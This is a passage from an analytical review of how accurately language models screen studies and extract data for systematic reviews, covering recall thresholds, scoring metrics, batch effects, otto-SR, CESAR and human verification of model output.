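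A pilot tests the model on the review that will use it. People screen a random sample of the records, and the team compares their decisions with the model's before the model screens the rest. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, recommend that the team decide in advance how many eligible studies it can accept losing. If the model loses more than that in the pilot, the team should revise the prompt, change the model or return to human screening. One criterion they suggest is that the lower confidence limit for recall should exceed 80%.

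Even that modest standard requires people to screen many records. Suppose again that 100 of 5,000 records are eligible. To rule out a recall below 80% with 95% confidence, people must screen about 665 records, and the model must keep all of the 13 or so eligible studies among them. To rule out a recall below 95%, they must screen about 1,965, and the model must again keep every eligible study. The pilot also ends before the assisted work begins. During the pilot, people usually screen without seeing the model's answers, but later they may see a suggestion beside every abstract and know that the model has just passed its test.

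In a prospective comparison, people and the model separately screen all the records of a new review. Because the review is new, the model can't have learned the answers from a published version, and the team can re-examine disagreements while the eligibility rules are fresh in mind. Nine of the 29 evaluations that Madeyski and colleagues examined were prospective. The trial of GPT-5 as a third reviewer by Vivekanantha and colleagues came close to this design for full texts. If the people don't see the model's decisions, the comparison can show which mistakes a second independent screener would catch, but not which ones a person would catch when checking the model's work.

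To compare finished work after people have checked it, researchers need a study within a review (SWAR), in which part of a live review proceeds in the usual way and part with AI assistance. Not every study called a SWAR fits this description. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, call their test a "non-concurrent" SWAR, although it replayed a Cochrane review that was already finished.

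Cochrane's own SWAR, called CESAR, is more ambitious. Gartlehner, in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, describes a plan to run it inside 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. Two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, won places from 48 submissions, and randomisation decides which tool a review gets. The study compares people working alone, people working with a tool, and the tool working alone, on abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. It measures the time from the start of a task to a verified output, and whether errors change the meta-analysis. (Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of the institutions behind the work, holds an equity stake in Nested Knowledge.)

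CESAR will drop a screening tool if its measured recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. This rule is good at removing bad tools once there is enough data, but passing it is weak evidence that a tool is good. A tool that kept 18 of 20 eligible studies would pass, because its interval runs from 68% to 99%. One that kept 180 of 200 would have the same 90% recall, but its interval would run from 85% to 94%, so CESAR would drop it.

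The two limits come from a survey of what people expect of AI in reviews. Three-quarters of respondents expected more than the lower figure, and three-quarters expected less than the higher one. Nobody derived the limits from the harm that a lost study does. They are also stricter than some human practice, since the single screeners in the crowd trial, with 87% recall, would fail the 95% test too once enough eligible studies had come in.

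### Why accuracy misleads

All the usual scores come from four counts, which together make up a confusion matrix. For the model in the 5,000-record example, they are:

| | Model keeps | Model excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 95 (true positives, TP) | 5 (false negatives, FN) |
| Ineligible | 490 (false positives, FP) | 4,410 (true negatives, TN) |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, here 4,505 out of 5,000, or 90.1%. A program that rejected every record would score 98%, because only 2% of records are eligible. In a benchmark that Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed, one small model reached 96% accuracy without finding any of the 172 eligible studies. Even so, 17 of the 29 papers they examined reported accuracy.

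Precision is the share of kept records that are eligible, here 95 out of 585, or 16%. A team can use it to estimate how many irrelevant full texts they will have to read, but precision depends heavily on how common eligible studies are. If 600 of the 5,000 records were eligible, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of 56%.

This makes Huotala and colleagues' standard for a useful model hard to apply across reviews. The standard is at least 95% recall with about 50% precision, and none of their models met it, except in a trivial case where the review's data contained only included papers. The model in the example wouldn't meet it either, though it saves people from screening 88% of the records. Nor would the single screeners in the crowd trial, whose precision would be about 8% if 2% of records were eligible. The seven larger models in SESR-Eval did poorly even on recall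 alone, averaging between 38% and 66% across the reviews.

Work saved is usually measured as the share of records that people no longer have to read, minus any extra work the model creates. By this measure, a model that rejected every record would save all the reading, even though it would miss every relevant study. Five of the 29 papers claimed that workload fell, and none of them counted missed studies against the saving.

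Madeyski and colleagues want researchers to report "lost evidence" first. This is the share of eligible studies that the model excludes, or one minus recall, which is 5% in the example. A record that the model fails to classify should count as kept, since a person will have to look at it. They also want researchers to publish all four counts so that readers can calculate any score they need. Only seven of the 29 papers published them.

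To rank models on a single number, they start from the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the model's decisions track the correct ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. A program that rejects everything gets no score, because the formula divides by zero. The model in the example scores 0.37.

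The MCC treats losing an eligible study and keeping an irrelevant paper as equally bad. The weighted version, WMCC, addresses this by multiplying both counts of eligible studies (TP and FN) by a chosen weight before applying the same formula. With a weight of 10, the example has 950 weighted true positives and 50 weighted false negatives, and its score rises to 0.74.

The choice of score can decide which model a team picks. Madeyski and colleagues recalculated the SESR-Eval results for one review with 9,695 records, 515 of them eligible:

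| Model | Eligible studies lost | Irrelevant records kept | Accuracy | MCC | WMCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 326 (63.3%) | 213 | 94.4% | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 226 (43.9%) | 331 | 94.3% | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 30 (5.8%) | 1,743 | 81.7% | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10 (1.9%) | 7,598 | 21.5% | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Ministral 8B | 0 (0%) | 9,180 | 5.3% | undefined | undefined |

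Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest accuracy but misses almost two-thirds of the relevant studies. Rejecting all 9,695 records would have given a higher accuracy, 94.7%. GPT-4.1 mini has the highest MCC but still misses 44% of the relevant studies. GPT-4o ranks first only on the weighted score (WMCC). The top model by MCC differed from the top model by WMCC in 12 of the 22 reviews that allowed the comparison, and in all 12 a weight below 7 was enough to change which model ranked first.

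In raw counts, choosing GPT-4o over GPT-4.1 mini would keep 196 more eligible studies and send 1,412 more irrelevant papers to full-text reading, or about seven for each extra study. At seven minutes per paper, that is about 50 minutes of reading per extra study. A review team can judge whether a study is worth 50 minutes of reading much more easily than whether 0.72 is better than 0.60.

In another reanalysis, the weighted score was clearly higher for a setting that lost 16 studies and kept 17 irrelevant papers than for one that lost 14 and kept 35. Yet if losing a study is ten times as bad as keeping an irrelevant paper, the first setting is slightly worse (177 against 175). It scored higher because the formula also rewards correct exclusions. Madeyski and colleagues admit that they have no independent reason for the weight of 10, and one of the papers they examined used 30. The WMCC seems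 best used only to rank models that have already passed a fixed limit on lost evidence.

### Why models and people disagree

A team can't tell from scores what went wrong. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasons for 108 disagreements between people and models, drawn from 1,044 papers in six software engineering reviews.

In about a third of the cases, the model inferred something about a paper that its title and abstract didn't support. In a review of AI as a tool for testing software, for example, models kept papers about testing AI systems. The next largest group was 23 cases involving papers on neighbouring topics. A review of time pressure among software developers accounted for 15 of these, including papers that mentioned time pressure only as a motivation. Other disagreements were about the meaning of a word. One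 model excluded a study done at Volvo Trucks because it did not count the company as part of the software industry.

Some of the errors came from the instructions. The time-pressure review accepted papers that met either of two criteria, but the models sometimes required both and so missed four eligible papers. The researchers found these papers by having a model judge each criterion separately and combining the answers with ordinary code. They recommend doing this in general, and also defining what each key term covers.

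The type of mistake also varied between reviews. In a review of women in open-source software, most of the 19 disagreements were over papers the models had dropped. In a review of generative AI in education, 15 of the 16 disagreements were over papers the models had wrongly kept. A team that knew only the second result would expect extra reading and might not think to look for relevant studies the models had dropped.

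Mäntylä and colleagues advise teams to concentrate their checks on borderline papers, such as those on which two models disagree. This is a good way to find flaws in a prompt, but it can't replace checking a random sample. The model looks less accurate on borderline papers than it is across all the papers, and checking disagreements misses the mistakes that both models make.

### What can make a good score wrong

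Five of the 108 disagreements turned out to be human error. In one, two people had overlooked a paper about time pressure that both models kept. If the researchers had assumed the people were right, each eligible paper that the people missed and the models kept would have counted as a false positive.

Correcting the reference standard can itself introduce bias. Fagerberg and colleagues tested four models on 790 records from a Cochrane review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks. Two reviewers rechecked the records where all ten runs of one of the two strongest models contradicted the original label, and they could see the models' decisions as they did so. They changed five records from "include" to "exclude", which left 93 eligible. The changes look reasonable, since the five were probably related publications that the Cochrane team had kept on file. But a model that rejected those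 five and kept the other 93 would have found 95% of the eligible records before the correction and 100% after it. As in the third-reviewer trial, mistakes that the people and the models shared stayed in the standard.

A model may also have seen the answers already, because published reviews can be in its training data. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, compare two medical students, one who scored 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper and one who scored 68% honestly. Fagerberg and colleagues can't rule out a leak, because the Cochrane review they used first appeared online in 2024 and earlier versions came before it. They argue that this matters less for their main question, how batch size affects a given model. That seems right, but a leak matters a great deal for the absolute scores. Only one of the 29 papers surveyed by Madeyski and colleagues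 reported using a finished review published after the model's release. A leak can't easily explain poor results, however, so the low recall in SESR-Eval remains informative.

A similar problem arises when researchers adjust a prompt or a decision rule until it works on the test records. Thomas and Hair say that teams should develop prompts on one set of records and evaluate them on another. One of the six reviews in the disagreement study shows how much such adjustments can change the results. The task was to find studies done in the software industry among 445 papers, and one researcher had chosen 33. The other reviews kept a paper if any model did. Under that rule, the models would have kept 228 papers in this review, and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, would have been 0.13. This was mainly because Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim of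 industrial relevance as proof.

The researchers instead required three models to agree, which left 43 papers and a kappa of 0.77. They disclose the change and explain that they wanted only the most notable papers. But they chose the rule using these same 445 papers, so it would take a test on new papers to show how well the rule works.

A model's score is uncertain when it is tested on few eligible studies. Another of the six reviews contributed a random sample of 100 papers, and people judged six of them eligible. A model that kept all six could still have a true recall as low as 61%, at 95% confidence.

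Published confidence intervals can leave out this uncertainty. Fagerberg and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 1.00 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.00) when it screened records in batches of 100. That interval describes how much the result varied over ten runs on the same 93 eligible records. Ten identical runs would give an interval of zero width even if there were only three eligible records. If the 93 are treated as a sample of similar records, a perfect score is compatible with a true recall of about 97%, and it does not show how the model would perform on other topics.

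Madeyski and colleagues advise against the standard binomial interval because abstracts in a review are not independent. This objection looks mistaken for a random pilot sample. The randomness comes from how the sample is drawn, so the usual calculation holds however closely the abstracts are related. If anything, the interval is slightly wider than necessary when the sample includes a large share of the abstracts.

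### Batches, repeat runs and new versions

Sending a model one record at a time is slow and expensive, so teams often send many together. Fagerberg and colleagues tried nine batch sizes from 1 to 790, with ten runs of each. GPT-5 mini's recall was 99% in batches of 100, 88% in batches of 200 and 48% in batches of 400. GPT-5 stopped returning usable answers at 400. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled all 790 records at once with 98% recall, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had lower recall on single records (85%) than in batches of 200 (98%). These results, like those of the gaze review, support piloting a model at the batch size of the real screening.

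Recall can stay stable even when many of a model's screening decisions change. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) compared screening records one at a time with screening them in batches of 20, a size that the earlier results suggest is safe, using 6,642 records from five of the SESR-Eval reviews. Depending on the review, batching changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama 3.3's decisions and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5 mini's. The table gives the net change, in percentage points, in the share of records each model kept.

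| Eligible records in the review | Llama 3.3 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Llama kept more records when few were eligible and far fewer when half were. Hida and colleagues suggest that a model may compare the records in a batch and tend towards including a moderate share of them. This is a guess, because only one review in the set was balanced. Telling the models the true share of eligible records made little difference, and it changed none of Llama's decisions in batches.

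In the review where 3.5% of records were eligible, batching improved Llama's overall score, an average of precision and recall that gives recall more weight. Compared with screening records one at a time, batching changed 101 decisions from "exclude" to "include", and 29 of those records were eligible. It also changed 13 decisions from "include" to "exclude", and the published counts imply that all 13 of those records were eligible. A team that checked only the overall score would have missed these 13 losses.

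Hida and colleagues ran each condition once, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. That is a real possibility for GPT-5 mini, which changed up to 9.3% of its batched decisions when they added one sentence to the prompt about the share of eligible records. Repeat runs of GPT-5.4 also differed in the gaze review. CESAR will measure this variation by repeating each fully automated task ten times within a single day.

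Repeating a test on the same day can't detect changes that come later, when a provider updates or withdraws a model. Flemyng and Lenkewitz tell reviewers to check that the model version and prompts are on record, and to ask whether performance can change over time. A record of the version lets others see what a team tested, but they can't repeat the test once the provider has withdrawn that version. If the team updates its review a year later with a newer model, it would need a new pilot. Published tests are little help because they take so long to appear. Fagerberg and colleagues say that most of the literature covers outdated models, and they published their own runs in April 2026, eight months after finishing them.

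## How accurate are AI-assisted screening and data extraction in real reviews?

Two research groups published very different results for AI screening in late summer 2026. In five review projects at Mahidol University in Bangkok, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash kept 179 of 181 eligible studies. In a review of crowding in emergency departments, Meta's Llama 3.3 kept 54 of 80 relevant records.

Both groups used models that were out of date by publication. The models' age doesn't explain the gap, since Llama 3.1, an older model, did nearly as well as Gemini in the Bangkok projects.

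### Screening recall from 67.5% to 100%

In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026) ran three models on the titles and abstracts from all five Bangkok reviews. The table shows how many eligible studies each model kept.

| Review topic | Records | Eligible | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
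|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh to prevent hernias | 3,937 | 18 | 18 (100%) | 18 (100%) | 16 (89%) |
| Antivirals after kidney transplant | 3,055 | 21 | 19 (90%) | 20 (95%) | 17 (81%) |
| Preventing osteoporotic fractures | 572 | 44 | 44 (100%) | 44 (100%) | 36 (82%) |
| High or moderate doses of statins | 2,890 | 30 | 30 (100%) | 27 (90%) | 23 (77%) |
| Cost-effectiveness of heart failure drugs | 365 | 68 | 68 (100%) | 67 (99%) | 56 (82%) |

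Qwen saved the most reading, keeping 377 of the 10,819 records while Gemini kept 824. But Gemini's list contained 31 more eligible studies, along with about 13 extra irrelevant papers for each one. At seven minutes per paper, reviewers would spend roughly an hour and a half on irrelevant papers for each additional eligible study, which most review teams would probably accept.

The perfect scores are based on few studies. The researchers calculated that a model that keeps 18 out of 18 eligible studies could still have a true recall as low as 77%. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening*, some researchers accept 95% recall, while Cochrane requires 99% from a tool that replaces human screening. To show a recall above 99% with 95% confidence, a model would have to keep about 300 eligible studies without missing any. The five reviews had 181 eligible studies in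 total, and Gemini missed two.

The models performed worse on full texts. Over three runs, Gemini accepted between 25 and 27 of the 30 eligible statin studies, and Qwen accepted 20. Looareesuwan and colleagues tested this stage separately, putting back any eligible study that a model had rejected based on its abstract. A team running both stages in sequence would lose the studies rejected at either one.

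Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, had two Llama models screen 1,888 records for a review of AI methods and compared their decisions with human decisions on 150 of the records. People had judged 80 of the 150 relevant. Llama 3.3 kept 54 of these, a recall of 67.5% (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%), and Llama 4 Scout kept 64, a recall of 80% (70% to 87%).

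In the review itself, a person settled any disagreement between the two models, and people also read records where either model's confidence rating was below 80%. These checks would have recovered some of the missed records, but not those that both models rejected with at least 80% confidence. If the models' mistakes were independent, about 5 of the 80 would have been missed by both, but the overlap could have been as large as 16.

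Wang, Qasem and colleagues drew the 150 records at random, and people judged 53% of them relevant. That suggests about 1,000 relevant records in the full set, but the workflow sent only 390 to full-text reading. Either the sample was unrepresentative or the workflow rejected most of the records that people would have kept.

### Why the results differ so much

Much of the difference probably comes from how each prompt told the model to handle an unclear abstract. Looareesuwan and colleagues aimed for 100% recall and accepted the extra reading that resulted. Experts on each review refined the prompt using five example records, and the final version told the model to exclude a study only if the abstract plainly contradicted a criterion. The emergency-department prompt instead asked whether each of three criteria was met and required all three for inclusion.

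Other tests also suggest that wording affects results. *PARIS* (2026) cites an evaluation of 18 models on three reviews. The models cut one reviewer's workload by 33% to 93%, depending strongly on how the eligibility criteria were phrased. When Sanghera and colleagues changed their prompts to favour inclusion more, the models kept more eligible studies and more irrelevant ones. They then ran their best combinations of model and prompt on all 119,691 records from 23 Cochrane reviews, of which about 270 were eligible. Recall ranged from 75.6% to 100%, and at most one in ten of the records kept was eligible.

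The two 2026 papers also defined eligible studies differently. In the Bangkok projects, an eligible study was one that belonged in the finished review, whereas in the emergency-department test it was an abstract that a person thought relevant. Many such papers are excluded after full-text reading. Only 32 of the 390 papers read in full ended up in the emergency-department review, although the team excluded 107 simply for being published before 2020. Some of the 26 records that Llama 3.3 missed would therefore have dropped out later anyway, so its recall of 67.5% does not mean that the review lost a third of its evidence.

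Models also make different errors. Gemini missed studies in which patients were taking osteoporosis drugs but the paper never stated their diagnosis. Llama had trouble when the comparison group received "standard care". Qwen sometimes required every item on a list when any one would have been enough, an error that Mäntylä and colleagues also found in software engineering reviews.

Some reviews are harder to screen than others, for people as well as models. Sanghera and colleagues had three researchers screen a subset of the same records and found that the models' recall on a review predicted about 20% of the variation in the researchers' recall. They suggest that difficulty varies because some reviews state their criteria more clearly than others.

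Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening*, also found large differences between datasets when they ran a small version of Llama 3.1 on six of them. The model's average recall matched the 86% they used as the benchmark for one human screener. It met their benchmarks for both recall and specificity on only two datasets, one on depression in animals and one on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, whose test set contained just six eligible studies. Some of the reviews may also have been in the model's training data.

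People who test these tools often report shortcomings even when their overall conclusions are positive. *PRISMA-LLM* (2026) examined 248 papers on automating reviews with language models, and 54% reported that the method was less reliable than its task required. Among the 118 papers with an entirely positive overall verdict, 52% reported the same shortfall. Across all 248 papers, 45% acknowledged small or narrow data and 32% acknowledged limited validation.

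### otto-SR and the 12 Cochrane reviews

The most ambitious accuracy claims concern otto-SR, a system that screens studies, extracts their data and assesses their risk of bias. Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025) present the system in a preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, which they have since revised. According to otto-SR's promotional page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a user uploads the search results and Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the PDFs into structured text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then screens the abstracts and full texts, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high extracts the data. Newer models have replaced all three.

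Cao and colleagues first tested screening on 32,357 records from five finished reviews, counting the original teams' decisions after full-text reading as correct. otto-SR had a recall of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for graduate-level researchers using the traditional two-screener method.

The extraction test used 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven reviews. otto-SR extracted 93.1% correctly and the human researchers 79.7%. To set the reference standard, adjudicators re-examined the original reviews' data without knowing where each answer came from.

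A third test covered otto-SR's risk-of-bias judgements on 345 studies from 12 reviews, without a human comparison group. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judgements scored 0.98 for randomised trials, 0.95 with a tool for observational studies and 0.74 with a tool for studies of diagnostic tests.

The researchers used otto-SR to repeat and update the main analysis of all 12 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane database, starting from 146,276 records. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original searches, but the preprint's first version described a median of two studies per review as probably missed by the original authors.

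otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. That still leaves room for losses. With 12 reviews, the usual formula gives an upper quartile of 0.25 when nine reviews lost nothing and the next one lost a single study. At least three of the 12 reviews therefore seem to have lost an eligible study.

When the researchers reran the meta-analyses with the extra studies and corrected data, two of the 12 reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. This suggests that the additions and corrections were sometimes enough to matter. But a small shift in an estimate can change its significance, so these three changes don't necessarily mean that doctors should act differently.

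#### Where people checked the output

The three changes in significance came from otto-SR's output combined with human checking. According to the preprint's current abstract, two people reviewed every discrepancy in the Cochrane test before the output was used in the meta-analyses. The abstract does not report how many corrections they made, which a team planning to copy the workflow would most want to know. Reviewing discrepancies also misses any mistake that otto-SR shared with the original reviewers.

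Earlier versions gave a different impression. The June 2025 abstract (reposted by Price, 2025) said that language models conducted reviews "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance", and did not mention human verification. It also said that otto-SR had done in two days what would traditionally take about 12 work-years. That figure appears to allow one year for each of 12 reviews, which would normally include planning the question and writing up the results. The two days can hardly include all the human checking either.

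Cao's conference abstract of May 2026 added the comparison of 114 studies with 64, but it kept the "superhuman" claim and the two-day figure, and still didn't mention the dual human review. The preprint's current abstract adds the risk-of-bias test and the human review. It drops the words "autonomously" and "superhuman" and the figures of two days and 12 work-years. The main accuracy figures are the same in all three versions, but the current wording fits the evidence much better.

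#### How good was the human comparison?

The 81.7% recall that otto-SR reports for two human reviewers is low. In the randomised trial of crowd screeners, pairs kept 97.5% of relevant studies. Elicit, which sells a competing tool, puts two human reviewers at 98% on abstracts and its own models at 97%. Aigner and colleagues' benchmark for a single screener, 86%, is also higher than otto-SR's figure for two. By these figures, otto-SR would be about as good as a human pair rather than far better.

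The comparison is rough because the higher figures are for abstracts only, while the otto-SR test seems to have included full-text decisions, where people can wrongly exclude more studies. The human screeners were also applying eligibility rules written by someone else. The three researchers in the test by Sanghera and colleagues did the same, and none had a recall above 77.5%. So 81.7% is plausible for outsiders, but it probably underestimates what the team that wrote the rules would achieve.

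Scoring is another weak point. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a rival system, points out that the otto-SR evaluation used a language model as a judge and reported no costs. Using a model this way would distort the accuracy figures if it accepted wrong answers as close enough or rejected right ones that were worded differently. *meta-pipe* still treats otto-SR's results as a standard of validation that its own system has not reached.

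Outsiders can't easily settle these questions because otto-SR was still unreleased in 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*. The health librarian who wrote that page had spoken to the developers but could not assess the tool without access to it. otto-SR reached the shortlist of nine for CESAR, Cochrane's trial of AI tools in live review updates. Gartlehner reports that it scored 7 out of 10 for alignment with the RAISE recommendations, one point more than Laser AI, although Cochrane ranked Laser AI higher overall. CESAR can add new tools during the trial, so an independent test of otto-SR is still possible.

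### Data extraction inside six live reviews

The best evidence on AI extraction with a human check comes from a study within six ongoing reviews. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, December 2025) compared extraction by Anthropic's Claude, verified by a person, with the usual extraction done entirely by people. The comparison covered 9,341 data elements from 63 studies.

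| | Claude, then a human verifier | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Extracted values that were correct | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The 9.0% remained after a person had checked Claude's work, so it does not show how accurate the model was by itself. Most errors under both methods were omissions. The values that either method produced were almost always right, but each method missed more than a tenth of the information in the papers. A verifier who only confirms the values already in the table would miss most of these omissions.

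The two methods gave different answers for 22.8% of the elements. Adjudicators then judged the answers and classified the errors without knowing which method had produced them. This blinding is important because it can be a matter of opinion whether two descriptions of a treatment agree or whether an error is major, and an adjudicator who expected the model to do badly might otherwise have judged its entries more harshly. An earlier version of the paper, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes the reference standard as "enhanced human data extraction", so people also supplied the answers that counted as correct.

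Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues call the design a prospective parallel-group comparison, not a randomised one. Both methods covered the same data elements, so neither had easier papers. But if people were not randomly assigned to the groups, one group could have had more careful or experienced people, which could explain part of a two-point difference.

The published confidence intervals are also probably too narrow. For incorrect data, they run from 8.4% to 9.6% with Claude and from 10.4% to 11.7% without, which are the widths expected if all 9,341 elements were independent. But the elements came from only 63 studies and six reviews, and a badly reported trial or a confusing form can cause many errors at once. The assisted method seems to have been about as accurate as the human one and possibly a little better. The published version is suitably cautious, concluding that AI assistance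 "may offer a viable, more efficient alternative", whereas the preprint had concluded that a language model can improve accuracy.

The time saving is larger, a median of 41 minutes per study, or about 43 hours across the 63 studies if that is typical. The researchers warn that they had trouble tracking time consistently, but even half that saving would be useful.

The study used three successive versions of Claude (2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet). All have since been superseded, so its figures are weak evidence of what errors a current model would leave for the verifier to fix.

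*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) tested how well Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and GPT-4o mini extracted data from randomised trials in hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics without a human verifier. The extracted values were mostly right, but all three models left out key information.

*Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* (Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues, 2025) reports higher accuracy for items such as the country or drug name than for numerical results. On a new dataset, GPT-4o's average accuracy was 84.4%. It rose to 96.3% after the researchers adjusted their extraction method, but that result still needs confirming on new data. They concluded that the system could not yet replace people for extracting numerical results, which a meta-analysis needs most.

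An accuracy figure also depends on how clear the right answer is. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) compared data extraction by language models and by people from 536 papers on simulations of COVID-19. The human extraction took about a year, and pairs of people agreed on only 74% of entries on average.

### When the model checks the person

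A person could instead extract the data and have a model look for mistakes. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a scoping review of health objectives in town planning. They gave it ten source documents, in two batches of five, along with the review protocol and the table a person had filled in.

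At first the table contained no known serious errors. Claude judged it accurate but suggested 15 corrections to citation details and 38 passages to add to the findings. Four of the corrections and eight of the passages were potentially useful. Many of the other suggestions were already in the table, and four of the passages did not come from the document in question.

The researchers then planted 39 errors and asked again, this time telling Claude to compare the table carefully with the sources. Claude found two: one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four random passages inserted into the table. It missed the entire columns and rows that the researchers had swapped. For two of the other random passages, it cited the page where the text supposedly appeared, which might reasonably lead a person to assume that it had checked the source.

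This was a small test of an old model, with deliberately simple prompts and difficult material. The same model was under 16% accurate when it extracted the more complex items itself. A current model given one document at a time might do far better. Still, the result is a good reason to test any model on a few planted errors before relying on it as a checker.

The task setup may also have hurt Claude's performance. Claude was given the completed table and asked to find errors in it, whereas GPT-5, as the third reviewer in the orthopaedic screening test, judged each paper separately and found a study that two people had missed. A team could do the same for extraction by having a model fill in a blank table and comparing it with the person's. In the six live reviews, the two finished tables differed on about 2,130 elements, or 34 per study. Rereading the source passages for those elements would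 take time, but it would expose every human error except those that both tables shared.

### Tests with newer models

*Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* (2026) used published Cochrane decisions and found higher scores, with 99.5% recall and 70.1% specificity for full-text screening and 95.6% accuracy for extraction. The screening results match those that Elicit advertises for its own product, so this may be a vendor's test. The published percentages imply that more than half of the papers were eligible, a much higher share than in typical search results.

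*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is the protocol for a closer successor to the study in six reviews. The new study had not reported results when the protocol appeared in June. The researchers plan to compare data extraction by Claude Sonnet 4.6 plus a human verifier with extraction by two people, using 100 randomly chosen trials in children. Only one team will use each method, so differences between the teams could again affect the result. A blinded adjudicator will check only the entries on which the teams disagree. The researchers will also test whether Claude can find and correct some of its own errors, first with a general request and then with a prompt naming the entries to fix.

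CESAR will apply a stricter standard, dropping an extraction tool if its measured sensitivity is below 90% or the upper limit of the confidence interval is below 98%. Claude with a human verifier had a sensitivity of 89.4%, with an upper limit of 90.1%, and would have failed both criteria. The people working without Claude would also have failed both.

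## Do people catch the model's mistakes when they check its work?

Suppose a model fills in 1,000 entries of a data extraction table and gets 80 of them wrong. A person checks every entry, corrects 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly changes 1% of the right ones. The person fixes 48 errors, misses 32 and adds about 9, so the finished table contains about 41 errors.

For a table of N entries, of which the model got W wrong, the calculation is:

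errors left = W × (1 − c) + (N − W) × s

Here c is the catch rate and s is the share of correct entries that the person changes to wrong ones. The table shows how the result changes with c and s.

| Model's wrong entries | Catch rate | Right entries spoiled | Errors left in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60% | 1% | 41 |
| 40 | 60% | 1% | 26 |
| 80 | 80% | 1% | 25 |
| 80 | 70% | 2% | 42 |
| 10 | 60% | 1% | 14 |

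Halving the model's errors has almost the same effect as halving the share that the checker misses. A more suspicious checker catches more errors but also spoils more correct entries, which can cancel out the gain, as in the fourth row. In the last row, the check makes the table worse. When a checker catches 60% of errors and spoils 1% of correct entries, checking helps only if the model gets more than about 16 entries in 1,000 wrong.

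Researchers who validate extraction tools seldom measure how often people catch the tools' mistakes. The study within six live reviews, for example, reported error rates only after a person had verified Claude's work, so readers can't tell how many mistakes the verifier caught. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, a test of GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 on orthopaedic studies, describes most of the models' faults as minor omissions that people can easily fill in during verification. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how well people will check, not a measured result.

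People miss many errors when they check other people's work, so the baseline for comparison with checking a model's work is low. In the trial by Tang and colleagues, cross-checking cut the share of studies with errors by about a third. Checkers may have caught a larger share of the individual errors, since a study with two errors would still count as wrong after someone fixed one of them.

### AI advice sways people who screen abstracts

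*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making*, a January 2026 preprint, reports the experiments closest to real screening. The researchers preregistered the experiments and recruited 977 people: Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees and Western professionals. Each person judged whether abstracts belonged in a review. The researchers randomly assigned people to see an AI recommend the abstracts, see an AI advise against them, or see no AI input. Everyone saw some abstracts under a prestigious journal's name, some under a less prestigious journal's name and some with no journal name.

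AI advice biased decisions in all three groups, and the researchers call its influence strong and consistent. Journal names mattered much less. Their main effect was to make people include more irrelevant abstracts when the name was prestigious.

The preprint's abstract reports the direction of the AI effect but not its size, and it doesn't give separate results for right and wrong advice, so it can't show how often people caught the AI's mistakes. The direction does mean that a wrong disapproval from the AI could persuade a screener to drop an eligible study.

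The task is similar to screening for a systematic review, although the graduate students and professionals may not have done such screening before. The advice may be less realistic. Each person apparently saw only one kind of advice, so the AI must have been wrong about many of the abstracts. People would have more reason to trust a model in actual use that was right nine times out of ten, so they might be less likely to question its occasional wrong exclusion.

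### Copying slips are easier to catch than misapplied rules

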